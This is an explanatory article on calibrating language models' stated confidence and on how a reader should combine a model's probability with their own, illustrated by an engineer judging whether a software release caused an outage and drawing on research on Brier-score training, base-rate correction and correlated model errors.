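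Confidence levels can be perfectly calibrated even when the updates that produced them are wrong. Suppose that, after reading the log, a model raises its confidence that the release was to blame from 60% to 80% for 50 outages, and from 30% to 80% for another 50. The release was to blame in 44 of the first group and 36 of the second, so 80 of the 100 claims at 80% are true. But the first group should have ended at 88%, a gain of 6.9 decibans instead of the stated 4.3, and the second at 72%, a gain of 7.8 decibans instead of 9.7. A formula that uses only the final 80% can't correct both, so the engineer needs the logistic regression that takes the starting figure and the update as separate inputs.

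### Training with a proper score

Developers can instead train a model to state better figures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 to add a probability to each answer. The target was the model's success rate on similar questions. According to the survey, prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence.

Newer methods build the Brier score into reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues (2026) use the following reward, as Wang and colleagues describe it:

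$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model writes 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it writes 100%, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Right-or-wrong grading would give 0.6 in both cases. Because the Brier score is proper, the best figure to write is the true chance of being right, and the expected reward is then that chance squared. The model therefore still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

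*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, separates training for correct answers from training for confidence. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, developers first train the model to answer correctly, then train only its confidence, without changing its reasoning.

Similar training can work well. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut expected calibration error from 38 points to 5, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.230, so the trained model had learned more than its overall success rate.

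Wang and colleagues explain why the reward can fail. A model learns only from the figures it happens to write during training. They sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Writing $\pi_i$ for the probability that the model writes figure $i$, $u_i$ for that figure's expected reward and $J$ for the average over all figures, the pressure on the model to write figure $i$ more often is

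$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training therefore barely reinforces a figure that the model almost never writes, however good that figure is. Suppose 60% is the right figure, but the model writes 95% on 98 tries in 100 and 60% on the other two. Training then reinforces 60% about 13 times more weakly than if the model wrote both figures equally often.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had changed how often it gave each of the few confidence figures it used most, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

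Wang and colleagues address this by showing the model examples from the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. Each example's target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that answer, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which average to the true 60% across all 50 attempts. The model trains only on the confidence figure in wrong answers, so it doesn't learn their reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and ranking for five training methods over 16 benchmarks, with comparable accuracy.

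Cacioli had a similar problem when training the small Gemma 3 4B to state confidence, using its success rate over ten attempts as the target. The preregistered version left out questions on which the model's usual answer was wrong, so almost every training example had a high target. The model's ability to rank its answers fell from 55% to 51%. Including those questions raised it to 77% in an exploratory test, but accuracy on trivia dropped from 57% to 50%, and the model wrote almost only 5% and 95%. Answers at those levels were right 22% and 77% of the time. Rescaling could correct both figures, but a model that uses only two figures can't report a rise from 60% to 80%.

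None of these rewards scores a change in confidence. A model that always wrote the correct probability given everything in the prompt would also update correctly, but actual training falls well short of that. The Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score on EDB-Bio, yet its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) also found that training models to rate their confidence in single questions didn't help them compare their confidence in two questions, or vice versa. Training on several tasks gave broader gains. Developers who want good updates should probably train and test on before-and-after pairs of confidence figures.

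### Training on a Bayesian reasoner's answers

Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Communications*, trained models on a task that requires repeated updating. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three new flights to a user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each. A computer program can solve this exactly with Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the user actually preferred.

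Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined what those copies had learned. With Gemma 2 9B, the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time. The copy trained on the user's real choices agreed with it 69% of the time, and the untrained model about the third of the time expected by chance. This measure favours the first copy, because it scores agreement with the program that copy was trained to follow.

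Correct answers teach less than the answers of a program that is sometimes wrong, because after only one or two rounds nobody could work out the user's choice from the evidence. The program's answer shows what the evidence supports, whereas the user's answer also depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed. Similarly, it may be reasonable to suspect the release from what is in a log, even if a failed disk turns out to have caused the outage.

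Tsvilodub and colleagues found that both trained copies gave equally good recommendations when the evidence came in a different order, as Bayes' rule requires. Probes could also recover the program's beliefs about the user from the models' internal activity, more accurately in the copy trained on the program's answers. Transplanting that copy's beliefs into the other one increased its agreement with the program, but not to the same level. Training on the program's answers had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and how it acted on them.

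The models' probabilities were less accurate. The models put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did, so the researchers compared them with a sharpened version of the program's probabilities. The training had rewarded picking the right flight, not stating how probable it was. The models also didn't write percentages, so these tests don't show whether the training would make a written rise from 60% to 80% more accurate. To train a model this way on outages, developers would also need an exact reasoner for it to copy, which requires knowing the missing likelihoods.

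### Moving the arithmetic outside the model

The engineer could ask the model only for a prior and likelihoods, and do the multiplication herself. This would avoid arithmetic errors, but it may make the forecasts less accurate. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a forecasting system that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a short record containing its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy reports that forecasts were less accurate when he applied Bayes' rule to likelihoods estimated by the model than when the model revised the probability itself.

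This agrees with the comparison by Chen and colleagues. An explicit calculation relies on poor likelihoods, and it can also count the same evidence twice when news reports overlap, which an overall judgement might avoid.

Keeping the record helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but gave GPT-5.4 no clear benefit. On questions from prediction markets, it reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. The market's own forecast, which was in the prompt, would have scored about 0.034, so without the record the model was making that forecast worse. Murphy doesn't know why, but when the record was kept, repeated forecasts agreed more closely with one another for the two Gemini models and not for GPT-5.4. The gain may therefore come partly from steadier searching and reasoning. It doesn't show that each update was the right size. Rescaling Gemini 3.1 Pro's final forecasts brought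 no clear improvement.

Calculating the update outside the model works better when the likelihoods come from data. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a model would solve a mathematics problem while the model was still working on it. At each stage of the reasoning, they took a reading, such as the model's uncertainty about its next words. They used past attempts to estimate how common each reading was when the final answer was right and when it was wrong. A separate program then used the ratio of these two likelihoods to update the probability.

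In all nine settings in the main results, this improved the Brier score by 0.01 to 0.18 compared with a moving average of the same readings. Its ranking was better than that of the best standard method in only one of the nine. To improve the ranking, Song and colleagues had to add other kinds of evidence, such as signs that the model was checking or correcting its work. Successive readings also overlap heavily, because each covers all the text so far, and the researchers acknowledge that their formula doesn't represent this properly.

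The engineer already has one counted likelihood ratio, about 2 for timeouts, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8. If she rescales the model's 60% to 50% and applies that ratio, she gets 67%, with a range from 58% to 74%. To include a second feature, such as an error message naming a function from the new release, she would have to count it among outages that also had timeouts, and only a few of the 200 past outages may have both.

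## How far a reader should move on a model's conclusion

The engineer has her own estimate of the probability that the release is to blame, and she has to decide how far the model's answer should move it. It helps to treat the model's "80%" like a positive result on a medical test rather than as a probability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model writes 80% when the release is to blame, compared with how often it writes 80% when something else is.

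### The verdict as a test result

Her 200 past outages supply both numbers. A release caused 100 of them and something else caused the other 100, so the counts from her reliability table convert directly into likelihood ratios:

| The model wrote | Release to blame (of 100) | Something else (of 100) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 16 | 24 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 | 1 |
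| 80% | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 24 | 6 | 4 |

An 80% from this model is 1.8 decibans of evidence that the release is to blame, and a 90% is 6 decibans. A 60% is no evidence at all, even though it looks like mild support, because the model gives that figure equally often whether or not the release is to blame.

The counts are small, so the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, and her record doesn't quite establish that an 80% is evidence at all. She can pool the last two rows to count every outage for which the model wrote 80% or more, which gives 54 of the release outages and 26 of the others. The ratio is then 2.1, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.0.

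Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, treat models' verdicts in the same way. They asked seven open models whether a given answer agreed with a reference answer, and compared the verdicts with human labels. With the standard prompt, the smallest model accepted about 88% of the correct answers and 79% of the wrong ones, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, or half a deciban.

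### When the base rate changes

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80% on a set of claims of which half are true. Its 80% verdict raises the odds from 1 to 4, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4. The company then starts asking the model about every outage, including those that begin days after the last release, and releases cause only 5% of these outages. The prior odds are now 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 0.21, or a 17% probability that a release caused the outage.

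The figure drops so far because far more of the outages now have other causes, even though the model distinguishes the two kinds as well as before. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that a release was the cause in 40% of release outages and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 outages, 50 are due to a release, and the model gives 80% for 20 of those. It also gives 80% for 95 of the other 950, so only 20 of its 115 verdicts are right.

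Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction, which they describe as well known. With $p$ for the stated probability, $b$ for the base rate where the model was calibrated and $b'$ for the new one, the two-way version in odds is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

One example is a medical study that deliberately recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A program trained on that study will overstate the risk of disease in the general population unless somebody corrects its output.

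The formula assumes that only the mix of true and false claims has changed, and that the model treats each kind as it did before. That may not hold for the outages. All 200 in the engineer's record followed a release, so even releases that hadn't caused the outage looked suspicious. If the last release was three days ago, there is less reason to suspect it, so the model's false alarm rate may fall well below 10%. The ratio would then be higher than 4, and 17% would be too low.

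The correction also fails if the model has already made it. If the prompt mentions that releases cause 5% of outages, the model may lower its own figure. If it correctly gives 17% and the engineer applies the formula again, she gets 1%. She can check by asking about one outage twice, with a base rate of 50% in one prompt and 5% in the other. If the odds fall by a factor of 19, the model has made the whole correction, and if they stay the same, it has made none. If the result is in between, she needs counts from the new kind of case.

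She may not know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it without finding out what caused any of the new cases. The older one uses how often the model gives a particular verdict. If the model writes 80% for 10% of the outages that a release didn't cause and 40% of those that a release did, and it writes 80% for 11.5% of the new outages, then the estimated base rate is 5%, because 11.5% is one-twentieth of the way from 10% to 40%. Their own method starts with a guess at the base rate, uses it to correct every figure, takes the average corrected figure as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

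They tested the older method and their own on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on equal classes. When the true share was 10%, the older method estimated 18.1% and theirs 14.7%, so both erred towards the equal split in the training data. Correcting with their estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share. The method needs reasonably good probabilities, so someone using a language model's written percentages should rescale them first.

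### A reader who has seen the same log

Suppose the engineer reads the log herself and raises her estimate from 60% to 80%. Given the same log, the model makes the same change, which multiplies the odds by 2.67. If she then multiplies her new odds by the model's 2.67, she reaches 91%, but she has counted the log twice, much as the model did with her colleague's summary.

As when the model weighed her opinion, the ratio that counts is the one among cases that look the same to whoever is updating. With $V$ for the verdict, $H$ for the claim and $X$ for everything she already knows, it is

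$$\frac{P(V\mid H, X)}{P(V\mid \text{not }H, X)}$$

In her records, she had blamed the release in 70 of the 100 outages that a release caused and in 40 of the other 100. Suppose she made each of those guesses after reading the log and before seeing the model's answer. Sorting the outages by both verdicts gives these invented counts:

| Her guess | The model wrote | Outages | Release to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
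| Release | 80% or more | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Release | Less than 80% | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| Something else | 80% or more | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Something else | Less than 80% | 70 | 18 (26%) |

When she blames the release, she is right 64% of the time. If the model agrees, that rises to 70%, a likelihood ratio of 1.33, or 1.2 decibans. If she had used the overall ratio of 2.1, as though the model had evidence of its own, she would have reached 78%. When she blames something else and the model blames the release, the probability that the release is at fault rises from 33% to 60%, a ratio of 3. The model's disagreement is more informative than its agreement because she already expected anyone reading that log to agree with her.

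Professionals make the mistake of ignoring this overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without a program's probabilities for the same images. The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists. Yet seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses got better when the program was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain.

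In the best-fitting model of updating, the radiologists treated the program's reading as independent of their own and gave its evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving advice too little weight can't by itself make a decision worse, but ignoring the overlap between the two readings can, and can even move the reader in the wrong direction. For example, if one patient in ten has a disease and the program gives a particular patient a 40% chance of having it, that looks like support for the diagnosis. But to a radiologist who is already at 90% after seeing the same image, it may be a sign that the image is less clear than she thought.

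### Agreeing runs and agreeing models

Asking the model ten times, as the engineer did to measure the effect of the log, gives a steadier estimate of what that model concludes, but the answers don't count as ten independent sources. If five independent sources each had a likelihood ratio of 4, their agreement would have a ratio of 1,024 and would raise her confidence from 50% to 99.9%.

A standard formula converts $N$ verdicts whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

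$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where a correlation of 0.3 would make eight attempts worth 2.6 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez measured much higher correlations. With the standard prompt, five runs of one model were worth between 1.10 and 1.66 independent runs. The formula never gives more than $1/\rho$ independent runs, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand runs are worth less than two.

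As a rough guide, the engineer can raise the ratio for one run to the power of the effective number. If five runs each give 90%, the combined ratio is between 4.6 and 10, which moves her from 50% to between 82% and 91%. A better method, which needs no formula, is to count how often all five runs named the release as the cause in past outages of each kind.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows why asking one model the same question repeatedly does so little to reduce error. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model's runs scattered independently around its own average answer to a question, but that average was wrong, so averaging more runs only brought the result closer to a wrong number. Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by a median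 of 1.7%, compared with the 74 to 79% expected if the errors had been independent and centred on the truth.

When copies of a model debated the question for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93% but their shared error did not change, so they agreed more without becoming much more accurate. The models tested had up to 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply to a leading model.

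Agreement between different models is stronger evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model, though models from separate developers are less independent than a reader might expect. In the same study, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Three studies of models that grade or label text have converted such correlations into an effective number of independent votes: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops.

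| | Verdicts | Worth, in independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 runs of one model | 1.07 to 1.81 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models from 7 families | About 2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | About 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 open models | 3.51 |

The studies disagree about whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted the same pattern, but found that family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. More accurate models may also give less useful second opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests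 and 60% on another. It also found more overlap between more accurate models.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But nobody knows which model is best until they have the correct answers, and the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed all of its members.

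Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which make even good forecasters wrong in the same direction, rather than from mistakes the models share.

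The engineer can measure how much her two models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs every run of one model with every run of the other on the same question. It excludes pairs in which both are right, then calculates the share of the remaining pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. If both models often blame the release when a disk has failed, their agreement on the next outage is little more evidence than one model's verdict.

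### How well people use a model's answer

Knowing the right ratio doesn't seem to be enough. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each saw 160 photographs. For each one, they stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw a program's recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21"), and could then revise their figure. Half of them learned how often the program was right, which was 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. This information hardly changed how they updated.

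People kept their original figure in 79% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the program alone was 76.3% accurate. For 91% of participants, copying the program would have given more accurate answers than their revised ones.

People who changed their figures moved least where Bayes' rule calls for the largest change. When the program's answer contradicted a figure just on the other side of 50%, the average change was 8 points. When the answer was "over 21" and people had given that almost no chance, their average rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Applying the program's ratio of about 2.8 would have raised it to only 7%. The large jump may still have been sensible, since many of those extreme first figures were probably overconfident. Kovach and colleagues found that rules in which people mix their own figure with another one fitted the average answers better than a distorted version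 of Bayes' rule.

People don't always underweight a model's figure. In forecasting tasks in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who saw recommendations from two AI systems gave 35% of the weight to their own first forecast and 65% to the two systems together. A model's confidence can also affect how sure people feel. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who were given no explanations rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low, a small but reliable difference.

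Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose avoiding the problem by having a person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. Using over 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, Berger and colleagues calculated that this method would have been right 4.45 percentage points more often than showing people the AI's advice.

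The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it in only 34% of cases, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tiebreaker was worse at rejecting wrong advice (47% against 80%), but the AI was right often enough that there was still a net gain. The method needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, and it did worse than advice with explanations on fake hotel reviews, which people could hardly distinguish from real ones. The easiest part for the engineer to adopt is writing down her own figure before she opens the model's answer.

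### Adopting, averaging or measuring

Suppose she has done that. She blames the release, which her record makes a 64% judgement, and the model writes 80%.

| Policy | Her new figure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the model's figure | 80%, or 60% after correction | A good record for the model on this kind of question |
| Average the two figures | 72% | Nothing |
| Use a measured ratio | 70% | Past cases with both verdicts and the outcome |

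**Adopting** the model's figure makes sense when the model has been well calibrated on similar questions with a similar base rate, and the reader has nothing to add. Most of Kovach's participants were in roughly that position. The engineer isn't, since her model is right only 60% of the time when it writes 80%, and adopting even the corrected figure would mean ignoring what she knows. For a yes-or-no decision, a reader can use a mixed rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a switch point, a level of model confidence above which a person should follow the model and below which they should follow their own judgement. The engineer's guesses are right 65% of the time. If that holds whatever the model writes, she should follow the model when it writes 90% or 20%, because it is right 80% and 75% of the time in those cases, and follow her own judgement otherwise.

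Averaging the two figures is reasonable when neither party has a track record. Whatever the outcome, the average's Brier penalty is never higher than the mean of the two separate penalties, which protects a reader who doesn't know which figure to trust. But an average always lies between the two figures, which is wrong when they rest on different evidence. Suppose both parties start at 50%. The engineer knows that somebody skipped a test before the release, which raises her estimate to 60%. A well-calibrated model reaches 80% from the log alone. The combined evidence supports odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6, or 86%, but the average is only 70%. Averaging also doesn't correct a base rate that both parties have wrong.

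**A measured ratio** is best when there are enough cases, because it uses "80%" only as a label, so it doesn't matter whether the model exaggerates. The ratio has to come from the same version of the model and the same kind of question, and account for what the reader already knows. The engineer's 70% comes from 60 outages, so chance could shift it by about 12 points either way, and the average of 72% fits her data just as well. If she had no record of verdicts but knew the model's update slope, she could add the corrected update to her own log odds, provided she hadn't read the log.

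### A template for reporting an update

A colleague can check the engineer's conclusion only if she reports where each number came from. This is the outage written up in full, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without the release an hour earlier, the service would not have failed |
| What will settle it | Withdraw the change and replay the same traffic; failing that, the incident review |
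| Model and method | Exact name and version; written percentages; ten wordings, each in a fresh conversation with and without the log |
| Evidence added | The complete server log for that hour, chosen before anyone read it and saved with this report |
| Before and after | 60% and 80%; a rise of 20 points with a standard error of 2.5 |
| Implied strength | Likelihood ratio 2.67, or 4.3 decibans |
| Control | A log from an unrelated service gave 66%, so about 3.1 decibans belong to this log |
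| Record | 200 past outages after releases, half of them due to the release; the model wrote 80% or more for 54 of those and 26 of the rest |
| Base rate here | Also an outage soon after a release, so no adjustment |
| Overlap | The engineer read the same log and blamed the release before seeing the model's answer; the ten runs count as one witness |
| Reader's own update | From 64% to 70%, based on 42 of 60 past outages; give or take 12 points |
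| What would lower it | The service fails again after the change is withdrawn |

In a message to her team, she could shorten this to two sentences: "After reading the log, the model went from 60% to 80% confident that the release was to blame. When it writes that and I agree, the release has been to blame in 42 of 60 outages, so I'm at 70%."
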